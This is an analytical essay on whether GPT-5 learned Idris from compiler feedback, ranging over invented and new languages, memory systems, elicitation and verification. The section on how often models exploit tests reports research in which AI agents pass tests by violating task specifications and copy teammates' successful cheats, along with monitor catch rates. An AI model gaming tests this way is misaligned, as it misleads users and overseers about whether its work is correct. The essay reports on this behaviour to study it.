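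| Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| PyLang, interpreter only | 16.5% |
| PyLang, with short examples of correct code | 40.3% |
| PyLang, with a rule about indexing | 37.4% |
| PyLang, with both | 58.0% |
| Python | 87.5% |

The indexing rule included a warning that PyLang does not accept expressions such as `grid[i][j]`, which are common in other languages. Without the added help, models often used such expressions, wrote `for` loops and called functions that PyLang doesn't have, even though the prompt listed these restrictions. GPT-5 apparently made the same sort of mistake when it wrote a Haskell guard in Idris.

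Both additions responded to errors that the researchers had seen the models make, much as compiler messages respond to the mistakes in a particular program. The additions raised the score by more than 40 percentage points when the full definition of the language had not been enough. In Idris, too, the reference manual helped GPT-5 much less than the loop did. But Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues chose the additions themselves, and the experiment doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.5 could have made the same corrections from error messages.

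The PyLang scores are also the best evidence that a language's similarity to familiar languages matters more than the amount of public code. PyLang had no public code, yet Sonnet 4.5 solved 16.5% of the problems with one answer each, and many of those problems came from programming competitions. Brainfuck has about 2,000 public projects, but no model in EsoLang-Bench solved more than 4% of much simpler problems on its first try. The models and problems differ, so the size of the gap means little, but if only the amount of public code mattered, the Brainfuck scores should have been higher than the PyLang score.

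### Knowing the method but not the language

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues also asked why the PyLang programs failed. They had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether Sonnet 4.5's PyLang and Python answers to each problem used the same algorithm. In a sample of 50 pairs, Opus agreed with the majority of three human judges 94% of the time.

Sonnet 4.5 used the same algorithm in PyLang as in Python for 79% of the problems, close to the 80% for Python and Java. It solved 112 problems in Python but not in PyLang, and for 77% of these it had still chosen the same algorithm in both languages. It solved only 8 in PyLang but not in Python. Most of its failures in PyLang therefore came from trouble writing an algorithm in the language rather than finding one. GPT-5's errors in Idris suggest that it had the same difficulty.

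Training on PyLang reduced the difficulty but did not remove it. The researchers trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 2,250 PyLang solutions, and trained separate copies on Python solutions to the same problems. For the largest model, with 32 billion weights, PyLang training cut the share of programs with syntax errors from 77% to 2.5% and raised the share of problems solved from 7% to 47%. The copy trained on Python solved 64%. The team also gave the two smaller models further training that rewarded programs for passing tests, which improved results in Python more than in PyLang.

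The authors conclude that models understand algorithms independently of any programming language. The evidence is good for Sonnet 4.5 but weaker for Qwen3. Qwen3's trained copies had nearly identical internal activations in the two languages, much as Guha found with a smaller Qwen model. But even the largest pair chose the same algorithm for only 51% of the problems, so similar activations evidently don't guarantee that a model will use the same method.

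## Whether GPT-5 learned Idris or went beyond its training

Li and Krishnamachari ask in their paper whether GPT-5 can "learn a new programming language" through feedback, and Gruet claims in the press release's headline that AI "Can Learn What It Never Knew". Whether GPT-5 learned Idris depends partly on how long new knowledge must last to count as learned.

### How long a correction lasts

Training has the most lasting effect because it changes a model's weights, so any improvement carries into every later conversation without a reminder in the prompt. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a method that rewards small open models for writing programs that behave correctly, whatever the language. After this training, the models made fewer basic mistakes in low-resource languages such as Lua, OCaml and Fortran.

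A model can also keep notes without any change to its weights. Software saves what the model writes and adds the relevant parts to later prompts. A note lasts until someone deletes or replaces it, but it helps only if the software retrieves it at the right moment and the model follows it.

The corrections in Li's loop lasted for only one exercise. In the exercise Bob, GPT-5 stopped writing Haskell guards after its first program failed to compile. The prompt for the next exercise contained nothing about guards and the weights hadn't changed, so GPT-5 was as likely to write one as it had been before Bob.

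Gruet acknowledges this limit, which Li hopes to remove, and writes that the system "essentially brute-forces its way to a solution". This seems to conflict with the headline, because people expect someone who has taught herself a language to remember it the next day.

The result could still be called learning, because GPT-5 could pick up a few facts about Idris during an exercise and use them until the exercise ended. A person with severe amnesia who works out how to open a lock has learned something in the same sense, even if she has to start again the next day. But learning the language would mean carrying facts about Idris from one exercise to the next, and GPT-5 had no way to do that in the loop.

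Saying that GPT-5 taught itself Idris also implies something about where the corrections came from. In the feedback loop, the compiler and tests detected the mistakes, and GPT-5 worked out how to fix them.

### The manual GPT-5 wrote for itself

GPT-5 came closer to teaching itself when it wrote a manual from its first-round errors. The manual remained available from one exercise to the next, and with it GPT-5 solved eight exercises it had failed before.

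The manual came from the same exercises, so this was not a proper test of learning. A student who writes revision notes from a marked exam will probably do better when resitting it, even if the notes are useless for any other exam. Li and Krishnamachari write that the manual "reduced repeated errors across tasks", but they don't report how many errors GPT-5 made while using it.

The manual's content was also weak because GPT-5 wrote it from failed programs, which showed what the compiler rejected but not what it would accept. GPT-5 had to supply the correct alternatives from its own knowledge of Idris, the same knowledge that had produced the errors.

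Notes written after the loop would probably be more reliable. By then GPT-5 had repaired 32 programs, and each repair had passed the compiler and the tests. After each success, Li could have asked GPT-5 to record what it had changed, then included those notes in the prompt for the next exercise. Several research groups have built systems that work roughly this way.

### Systems that keep notes between tasks

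*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called ACE. The model attempts a task, reviews what happened, and adds short entries to a playbook that it reads before the next task. An entry might contain a strategy, a fact or a common mistake, with a count of how often the entry has helped or done harm.

The researchers tested ACE with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which a model writes code to operate apps such as email. The model averaged 42.4% without notes and 56.1% with a playbook of notes it built up as it worked. When it also practised on separate training tasks beforehand, it averaged 59.5%. It wrote notes on each task only after attempting it, so the notes could only help with later tasks.

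ACE needs reliable feedback. On a task that involved labeling items in financial documents, the model's score rose from 70.7% to 76.7% when it could compare its work with the correct answers, but fell to 67.3% when it could not. A compiler and tests would give much better feedback than the model's assessment of its own work, so Idris should suit this kind of system.

Notes can also get worse over time. Zhang and colleagues describe a run of an earlier system in which the model rewrote all its notes after every step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long, and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens and its accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached without notes. ACE avoids this by adding and updating individual entries.

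In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) put more effort into deciding what to write down. Their system has a model attempt the same task eight times and compares the attempts to find what separated success from failure. It then writes a rule that states when it applies, and checks the rule against existing notes for overlaps and contradictions.

In one task, the model had to create a private project on a copy of the software site GitLab and add two people to it. It succeeded once in eight attempts. The resulting note was that a link labelled "Invite team members and collaborators" may open a help page instead of the page for adding members. The model had failed all eight attempts at each of four similar tasks without notes, but it succeeded every time with this note.

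Across all 764 tasks on copies of websites, the notes raised the average success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 64.2% to 72.9%. On the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, they raised it from 81.5% to 88.5%. Song and colleagues also gave the model a longer series of coding tasks and repeatedly tested it on 50 separate tasks along the way. After 400 tasks in the series, it solved 82% of the 50 test tasks. With two rival note-keeping systems, the model improved at first but ended up doing worse than it did without notes.

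Extra attempts account for large gains here too. On four of the five websites, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts without notes, but it solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. With notes, about 72% of its attempts on those four sites succeeded. A single attempt with notes was therefore nearly as good as eight without them, which is useful when nobody can tell which of the eight is right. But the system had also spent eight attempts on each task it learned from. Song and colleagues argue that a note-keeping method should have to beat simple retries before anyone accepts that it works.

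Some reported gains have the same weakness as GPT-5's manual. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) let models attempt each of 97 banking tasks four times and keep notes between attempts. Mistral Large reached 1.6 times its normal success rate when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times when it was also given the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Because the tasks were repeated, the model could improve by writing down the answers. The researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the note-keeping product they tested.

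### A test for learning

A better test of learning is whether GPT-5 solves more new exercises on the first try after working through earlier ones. Li and Krishnamachari's 56 exercises would be enough for a small version. Researchers could split them in half at random and let GPT-5 work through one half with the full loop, writing notes as it went. It would then get one try at each exercise in the other half, with the notes but no feedback. The researchers would then delete the notes and swap the halves, so that every exercise had a first-try result with practice and one without.

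Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, turn this comparison into a single number. They run each system once with its earlier experience and once without, and divide the improvement by the largest improvement that was possible:

```
gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)
```

If practice raised GPT-5's first-try score from 22 to 39, the gain would be 17 out of a possible 34, or 50%. A model that learns nothing from practice has a gain of zero, even if its score is high.

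Asawa and colleagues applied the measure to six kinds of work in which each problem reveals something useful for later ones. In one, a model answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names and prices in dollars, except for electronics, which are in cents. Halfway through, the researchers reorganise the database, so some of what the model has found out becomes wrong. The best system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of its earlier work in the prompt and no special memory system. Its average gain was 25.4%.

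GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% in the same way but only 8.6% with ACE, which was also the most expensive system in the comparison. So ACE's good results on AppWorld did not carry over to these tasks. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback contradicted them.

There is a clearer success in robotics. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes an agent that practised 42 simulated tasks and kept a bank of memories. One pass through the tasks raised its success rate across all of them from 26.4% to 57.6%. That figure includes tasks it had practised, but practice on one group of tasks also raised its success rate on a different group from 24% to 47%. The Idris experiment would have to show this kind of improvement on unpractised tasks.

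The order of the exercises could affect the result, because some teach more than others. *AhaBench* (2026) deals with this in a test where agents solve mysteries by asking questions. Each of the seven stories is used in turn as the final one, after the agent has worked through the other six. The agent also attempts each story with no preparation, and the difference between the two scores measures what it gained from experience. The answer to one story doesn't help with the next, so the agent has to learn to ask better questions.

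Another control would test whether the notes help because of their content. Song and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhao and others, who replaced the notes in several systems with meaningless symbols and found that success rates did not consistently fall. An Idris experiment should therefore include a run with meaningless notes of the same length.

GPT-5 would probably do better with notes, because many of its mistakes were of kinds that recur. A reminder to mark functions with `export`, or to avoid naming a function `isDigit`, could help in many exercises. How much better it would do is harder to predict. The manual GPT-5 wrote brought only a modest gain, but it lacked the fixes that GPT-5 found later.

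### The argument that GPT-5 transcended its training

Krishnamachari's remark that AI tools can "transcend their initial training" doesn't depend on whether GPT-5 remembers anything. It concerns how well GPT-5 performed compared with what its training would lead people to expect. As an argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-5's training data contained little Idris.
2. Without help, GPT-5 failed most of the exercises.
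3. With feedback, it solved nearly all of them.
4. Therefore, GPT-5's ability in Idris exceeds what its training gave it.

The first three statements are well supported if "little Idris" means a small share of the training data and not necessarily a small amount. But the conclusion follows from them only if we also assume that the first-try score shows everything that training had given GPT-5 for this work.

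The loop itself is evidence against that assumption, because GPT-5 had the same weights in the last round as on the first try. A language model with weights W that receives a prompt x produces any given program with a certain probability:

```
P(program | W, x)
```

Training fixed GPT-5's weights, W, and each round of the loop changed only the prompt, x, by adding material such as error messages. So everything GPT-5 did in the loop came from its weights or the prompt, apart from the randomness in each answer.

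The prompt supplied facts about Idris, such as that a name was undefined or that two definitions conflicted. To use them, GPT-5 had to understand the error message, find the code responsible, and think of another way to write it. It had learned these skills in training, presumably largely from code in other programming languages and discussions of it. The failures in Whitespace and Unlambda suggest that error messages are of little use without such skills and a rough idea of the language.

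This objection goes too far if it counts everything a model does with fixed weights as a product of its training, because then no such model could transcend its training and Krishnamachari would be wrong by definition. His remark is more interesting if read as a challenge to the older view that a model is "only as good as the data it has seen", which he contrasts with the Idris result. That view implies that a model will do badly in any subject on which it has seen little data. GPT-5's final score of 96% contradicts this, at least for a subject with good automatic feedback. Its first-try scores still fit the older view, since they were lowest in the language with the least public code.

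Krishnamachari's dates are more doubtful. He says people would have held the older view "maybe a year or two ago", but Self-Refine and Self-Debugging had already shown in 2023 that feedback could improve a model's answers without further training.

### Two explanations in the press release

Gruet's press release describes the result in two conflicting ways, and each implies a different explanation. If the ability was "always there but inaccessible", the loop was a form of elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools or more attempts to get a model to show an ability it already has. If GPT-5 did more than its training data could produce, some of the ability must have come from outside the model.

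The best case for elicitation starts from a comparison with a Haskell programmer who read an Idris tutorial some years ago. Suppose she tries 56 Idris exercises with pen and paper. She uses Haskell's guards and `fmap`, forgets `export`, and gets 22 right. Then she is given an Idris compiler and fixes nearly all the others. Few people would say she had gone beyond her education, because she could already program and the written test mainly measured how well she remembered the details of Idris.

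GPT-5's corrections fit this description. In the Bob exercise, it probably had to think of using `if` and `else` itself, since the likely error message doesn't mention them. It also solved 54 exercises without seeing any documentation in the loop. A compiler rejects mistakes and sometimes suggests a name, but it doesn't explain how to write a program, so most of the correct Idris in those 54 programs must have come from GPT-5's weights or the starting files.

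The comparison has one flaw, which is that the programmer would remember her corrections. By the tenth exercise she would have stopped writing guards.

The strongest evidence for the other explanation would come from a language invented after a model's training data was collected. No prompt could draw out facts about the language, because the model's weights wouldn't contain any. If the model still wrote working programs after reading the documentation and trying out some code, it must have got those facts from outside its training. PyLang, the invented language in the Amazon experiment, came close to this, but the models there could not run their programs.

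### A language from 2024

Cangjie, which the Chinese company Huawei released in June 2024, is a real general-purpose language that is nearly new to current models. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted 155 Python problems to Cangjie and tested three models from 2025 with several levels of help. At the highest level, a model could search the documentation, run pieces of code and submit programs to a set of practice tests, for up to 15 steps per problem. The researchers judged whether programs were correct using separate tests that the models could not see.

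| Model | No help | One search of the documentation | Up to five searches | Documentation and running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 40.0% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 59.4% | 65.8% | 81.9% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 solved only five Cangjie problems from memory, but 98 when it could read about the language and test its code. Most of that increase is unlikely to have come from better use of what it already knew.

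DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max were tested on translating 165 programs from Java into Cangjie. Each prompt contained a complete Java program, so the models only had to express an existing method in Cangjie. Without help, neither model translated any of the programs correctly. With the documentation and the ability to run code, DeepSeek-V3.2 translated 64% correctly and Qwen3-Max translated 72%.

Both running code and searching the documentation mattered. Qwen3-Max's score on the 155 problems fell from 73.5% to 53.5% when it could not run or submit code. It fell by the same amount when the model lost only its main tool for searching the documentation, even though it could still look things up in other ways. Shen and colleagues did not test a model with error messages but no documentation, which was GPT-5's situation in the Idris loop. DeepSeek-V3.2 would probably have struggled under those conditions,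 because only 5% of its unaided programs compiled. GPT-5 managed without documentation in Idris, which is another sign that it already knew much of the language.

Even Cangjie may not have been new to the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the problems without help, so it had probably either seen some Cangjie or guessed well from similar languages. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), a study of the young languages Gleam and MoonBit, has the same problem. Neither language is among the 358 that Qwen 3's developers list as supported, but the training data could still include either one.

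The Cangjie results show that a model can use facts it did not get from training, as the second explanation requires. But the models still relied on training for their ability to search documentation, interpret errors and program in other languages. They went beyond their training much as an engineer goes beyond her degree when she reads the manual for a machine released after she graduated.

GPT-5 probably relied both on what it knew about Idris from training and on what it learned from compiler errors. To separate the two, researchers could ask it a direct question about each of its first-try errors, without a compiler, such as whether Idris has guards, which module defines `snoc`, or what Idris calls Haskell's `fmap`. If GPT-5 answered correctly, it had known the fact but failed to use it. If it answered wrongly but had fixed the program after seeing the error message, it had probably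 learned something new from the message. Until someone tries this, elicitation of existing knowledge is the better explanation for most of the Idris result, because GPT-5 wrote nearly all of its correct code without anyone showing it how.

### First-try scores in tests of dangerous abilities

Elicitation matters most when a test checks whether a model could do something dangerous, such as helping to break into a computer network. The Idris result shows how much a tester can miss by stopping after the first try, while a criminal would use tools and try again. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* advises testing models "at the upper limit of their abilities", with carefully written prompts and external tools, to avoid underestimating them. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that evaluate AI, also includes elicitation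 experiments in its guidance on automated tests. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out how the testers prompted and equipped it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

Thorough elicitation costs money and has no obvious stopping point. Li, for example, chose her own limit of 20 rounds. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the institute advises interpreting any estimate of a model's hacking ability in light of the computing budget used to produce it. The gap between first-try and final scores won't always be as wide as in Idris, where the compiler responded quickly and precisely to every mistake. Someone attempting a dangerous laboratory procedure would get slower and vaguer feedback. Hacking is closer to Idris, because an attacker can often see at once whether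 a command has worked.

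## When nobody involved can check the answer

Neither Krishnamachari nor Li could tell whether GPT-5's programs were correct. For Krishnamachari, that is part of the work's appeal, which he described to Gruet as "getting an AI tool to do a task that we cannot do ourselves". The score of 54 therefore means that 54 programs compiled and passed the Exercism tests. How strongly this suggests that they are correct depends on what the compiler and the tests check.

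### What a compiler and tests guarantee

The Idris 2 compiler checks grammar, names and types, and it requires each function to cover every possible input unless the programmer asks for an exception. It does not normally require functions to finish, so a program that compiles can still run forever.

A passing test guarantees the right output for one particular input. The following function is supposed to find the largest number in a list that has at least one item:

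```
largest : List Int -> Int
largest []        = 0
largest (x :: xs) = max x (largest xs)
```

The first line states only that the function turns a list of whole numbers into a whole number. The second returns 0 for an empty list, and the third compares the first item with the largest of the rest. The function compiles, and it passes three reasonable tests:

| Input | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
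| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7, 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −3, −1 | −1 | 0 |

The last row shows the mistake. The function works through each list until it is empty, so in effect it adds a 0 to every list before looking for the largest number. A test with only negative numbers would expose this, but somebody has to think of writing one.

A stricter type could also expose it. In Idris a programmer can require `largest` to return a proof that its answer occurs in the list. The second line would then fail to compile, because nothing occurs in an empty list. A function that always returned the first item would still satisfy this type, so the programmer would also need to require a proof that no item is larger. With both requirements in the type, any program that compiled and finished would give the right answer, and the tests would be unnecessary. The two exercises printed in the paper have no such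 types, so tests are needed to check their solutions.

A solution can pass both checks and still break a requirement. A solution to Accumulate that used the forbidden `map` function would produce the same output as one that didn't, so Accumulate would presumably have counted as solved.

### Tests that had already guided the answers

GPT-5 had already used the tests for correctness to fix its programs in the 20-round loop, so submitting the finished programs to Exercism added little independent checking. GPT-5 had not seen the tests when it scored 22 on the first try, but the score of 54 includes programs that it may have adjusted to fit them.

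A program adjusted in this way can give the right outputs for the tested inputs without following the general rule, even if the model isn't trying to cheat. For example, a model shown that `largest` fails on the list of −3 and −1 might fix the result for that list but leave the underlying mistake in place for others.

Hidden tests guard against this. If researchers show a model half the tests and grade it with the other half, a program that only fits the visible tests will probably fail. Sharma and colleagues graded their coding agents on hidden tests for esoteric languages, and Li could have split each exercise's tests the same way.

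She could also have checked the programs without reading Idris, by comparing them with the Python solutions. GPT-5 had solved 45 of the same exercises in Python, and a short script could have run both versions on thousands of random inputs and reported any differences. If a program is wrong on a share q of inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests is:

```
(1 − q)^n
```

A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of passing ten random tests and almost no chance of passing 1,000. One that is wrong on only 0.5% of inputs still has less than a 1% chance of passing 1,000. Random inputs can miss rare special cases, such as an empty list, and GPT-5 could have misunderstood an exercise in the same way in both languages, but the comparison would have taken little effort.

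Li and Krishnamachari report no such comparison and no review of the solutions by anyone who knows Idris. Their other results suggest that few of the programs merely fit the tests. Most of the rounds on difficult exercises dealt with compiler errors, which don't reveal the expected outputs. The final program for the Bob exercise applies general rules about questions and shouting. Any program that passed every test as soon as it compiled can't have been adjusted to test output. The researchers should be able to count how many of the 32 repaired programs passed this way from their records of the rounds.

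### How often models exploit tests

GPT-5 does exploit tests in some circumstances. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written description, so a model could pass only by violating it. They told the models to follow the description, but let them see the tests and submit up to ten times. The table shows how often GPT-5 passed.

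| Tasks | Condition | GPT-5 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to real software projects | One expected output changed | 76% |
| Repairs to real software projects | Contradictory tests added | 54% |
| Repairs to real software projects | Contradictory tests added, with the option to stop and call a human | 9% |
| Short problems | One expected output changed | 2.9% |
| Short problems | Contradictory tests added, loose instructions | 92% |
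| Short problems | Contradictory tests added, strict instructions | 1% |

The Exercism exercises are more like the short problems, and they can all be solved honestly, which removes the main reason to exploit the tests. But Li's prompts told GPT-5 to fix the reported failures. That is closer to the loose instructions than to the strict ones, which told the models to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. We therefore can't use the rates in the table to work out how many of the 54 programs are faulty, but they show that GPT-5 sometimes passes tests without solving the problem honestly.

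Feedback made the models slightly more likely to exploit contradictory tests in these experiments. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised the success rate on the original software repairs from 80% to 83% and the rate of exploiting contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests brought exploitation close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks.

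Zhong and colleagues also had language models look for exploitation in the records of successful attempts. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the short problems and 42% to 65% on the software projects. So a second model could have done part of the review that Li and Krishnamachari could not do themselves, though they could not have confirmed its conclusions.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It lists how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The measure also covers agents that overstep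 the limits of a task, so these rates are not comparable with those from ImpossibleBench.

Seeing a cheat succeed can also make a model more likely to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests is accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 70% cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Li's plan to let the model carry lessons from one exercise to the next carries a similar risk. If the model's notes included a program that merely fit the tests, it might write more programs like it.

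### What useful feedback requires

Krishnamachari told Gruet that AI could do much better in other fields too, if people can supply "clear and correct feedback". A checker can give incorrect feedback by rejecting a good answer, which makes the model change something that worked, or by accepting a bad one, which ends the loop too early.

Repetition makes the second problem worse. Suppose a checker accepts any given wrong answer with probability f. If a model produces k wrong answers in a row, and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is:

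```
1 − (1 − f)^k
```

If f is 5%, one wrong answer has a 5% chance of getting through, but the chance that at least one of 20 wrong answers gets through is 64%. A checker reliable enough to grade one answer may therefore be too unreliable for a 20-round loop.

Feedback should also be specific, like Idris's messages about undefined names, and quick to repeat. Li's loop could have needed up to 680 checks. A compiler can do that many in an afternoon, but an expert who spent ten minutes on each would need 113 hours.

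The last condition is that passing the check should mean the task is done. The function `largest` passed its three tests but was still wrong, because the tests were incomplete. The fields to which Krishnamachari would extend the method differ most on this condition.

### Mathematical proof

Errors in proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose are harder to identify than Krishnamachari suggested in saying of an AI agent's proof that "it should be fairly easy to say this is incorrect" and to explain why. In February 2026 OpenAI published a model's attempts at the First Proof problems, a set of research questions from leading mathematicians, and wrote that it was hard to establish whether the attempts were correct without expert review. The company believed, after hearing from experts, that at least five were likely to be right.

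His remark is much closer to the truth for formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, usually by computer. Lean, the language most mathematicians use for this, has dependent types like those of Idris. In both languages a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. A tiny example in Idris looks like this:

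```
twoPlusTwo : 2 + 2 = 4
twoPlusTwo = Refl
```

The first line is the statement, and `Refl` is the proof that anything equals itself. The compiler calculates 2 + 2, finds 4 on both sides and accepts the proof. If the first line ended in 5, the compiler would reject the proof.

In Lean, a component called the kernel does this check. According to lecture notes from MIT, it is the only part that users have to trust, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Test cases are unnecessary because the statement covers every case. A model can use the error messages to repair a failed proof. Li and Krishnamachari cite Baldur, a system from 2023 that did this with another proof language, and they expect their own method to work in Lean.

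Since then, AI has produced proofs on a large scale. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that, by OpenAI's own count, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Fourteen other manuscripts needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

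About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The three withdrawn manuscripts shared a sign error and had no Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, would catch that kind of mistake.

The kernel cannot check whether the Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. The post gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as meaningful. People would soon notice this mistake because they couldn't prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would compile.

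For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result, and OpenAI never claimed it had. For many of the other papers, nobody had yet compared the statements systematically when the post appeared in November, although Xena had no reason to expect problems.

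Comparing them can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Compiling a proof can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the post's author could compile it only after borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel can also be wrong, and Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through.

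A mathematician who uses Lean is in a better position than Li and Krishnamachari were. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own results. They need not follow every line of the formal proof, but they know the theorem well and can ask whether the Lean statement matches it. The corresponding task for Idris was to judge whether the tests captured each exercise, which Li and Krishnamachari could have done from the exercise instructions without knowing the language.

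### Buildings and legal arguments

Krishnamachari's example from outside computing is an AI that designs 3D models of buildings and gets feedback after each attempt that the design is unsafe, is too expensive or distributes materials badly. The closest equivalent to a compiler here is structural-analysis software. It calculates the forces in each beam and column and can identify any that are too weak, so its feedback is specific and, for a simple design, takes little computation.

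However, it covers only the conditions that somebody entered. Imagine a beam resting on two columns, with hinges at every joint. A calculation of only the vertical forces would show that each column carries half the weight and nothing is overloaded, but a slight push from the side would fold the frame flat. The frame could pass a loop with only that check, just as `largest` passed tests with only positive numbers.

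The criteria also conflict. Strengthening a beam may put the design over budget, whereas an Idris program doesn't have to give up one correct answer to get another. People would have to set the limits for safety and cost before a loop could test whether a building is finished, and they would still have to judge other qualities themselves, such as whether anyone would want to live there.

Gruet reports that Krishnamachari also sees uses in "legal logic", as one of the fields with rules clear enough to produce objective feedback. Parts of legal work do have such rules, and software can check whether a cited case exists, a quotation matches the judgment, or a document arrived within a 30-day limit. A model could revise a brief until it passed all these checks, and the argument could still be bad.

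Legal arguments are hard to check because many legal rules depend on interpretation. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart's standard example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly covers cars, but lawyers could argue about bicycles or roller skates. A court can settle the question, but it may take months and won't consider 20 drafts of the same argument. A program that imitated a judge would be faster, but the loop would then tailor the argument to that program, whose errors might differ from a real judge's.

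### Translating Owens Valley Paiute

The press release also connects the Idris result to Owens Valley Paiute, a critically endangered Native American language with almost no public text. Jared Coleman, Krishnamachari's former doctoral student, works on translating it. Coleman, Krishnamachari and colleagues built the first machine translator for the language, which they describe in *LLM-Assisted Rule Based Machine Translation for Low/No-Resource Languages* (2024).

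Their method differs from Li's in that the language model never writes any Paiute. To translate an English sentence, the model breaks it into simple statements with a subject, a verb and sometimes an object. A conventional program then assembles the Paiute words and endings, following rules written by experts in the language. The program allows only valid combinations, so the result is always grammatical, whereas Li's loop corrects errors after the model makes them.

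Grammar is the part a compiler would check. To check meaning, the system translates the Paiute back into English and calculates how similar the result is to the original English, on a scale where identical sentences score 1. The translation back is fairly reliable, since the system correctly translated 98 of 100 random Paiute sentences into English. Unrelated English sentences scored 0.574 on average, and the researchers consider a score above 0.757 very unlikely for an unrelated pair.

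The score is too crude to guide corrections. The Paiute translation of "She is cooking" was correct, but it came back as "He is cooking" and scored 0.836, because Paiute has no separate words for "he" and "she". "My brother and I went hiking" came back as "The brother went. I went.", which omits the hiking but still scored 0.806. A threshold that accepted the first translation and rejected the second would have to fall in the narrow gap between these scores.

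*Comparing LLM-Based Translation Approaches for Extremely Low-Resource Languages* (Coleman, Rosales and colleagues, 2026) compares five systems on 150 English sentences. An improved version of the rule-based system did best overall. In another system, a model wrote Paiute directly from a short set of grammar instructions but sometimes broke the rules, for example by attaching a noun ending to a pronoun. Software could report such errors to the model much as a compiler does, so a loop like Li's might work well for Paiute grammar.

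People still have to check the meaning, and few are available. Intermediate speakers verified the translations because native speakers are extremely rare. The researchers warn that mistakes could spread through teaching materials with few fluent speakers to catch them. Coleman told Loyola Marymount University (2026) that accuracy is therefore even more critical for endangered languages, and that he aims for a translation close to the user's meaning rather than a perfect one. If a user enters "The dog is running and jumping", the system might return a note that it can't translate the sentence exactly and offer two shorter ones instead.

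### Work without a checker

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The Idris experiment suggests one reason for it. A model can use an automatic checker to correct its answers while people are using the model, and developers can use it to reward good answers during training. Both are harder for a legal strategy or the look of a building, because people have to judge the result and may disagree.

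Programming also raises open-ended questions that compiling and testing can't settle, such as whether a program is easy to read, whether another programmer could safely change it later, and whether it solves the problem its user actually has. These matter little on Exercism, because each exercise is short and comes with a fixed description. In a large software project, GPT-5's code could pass every test and still leave most of those questions unanswered.
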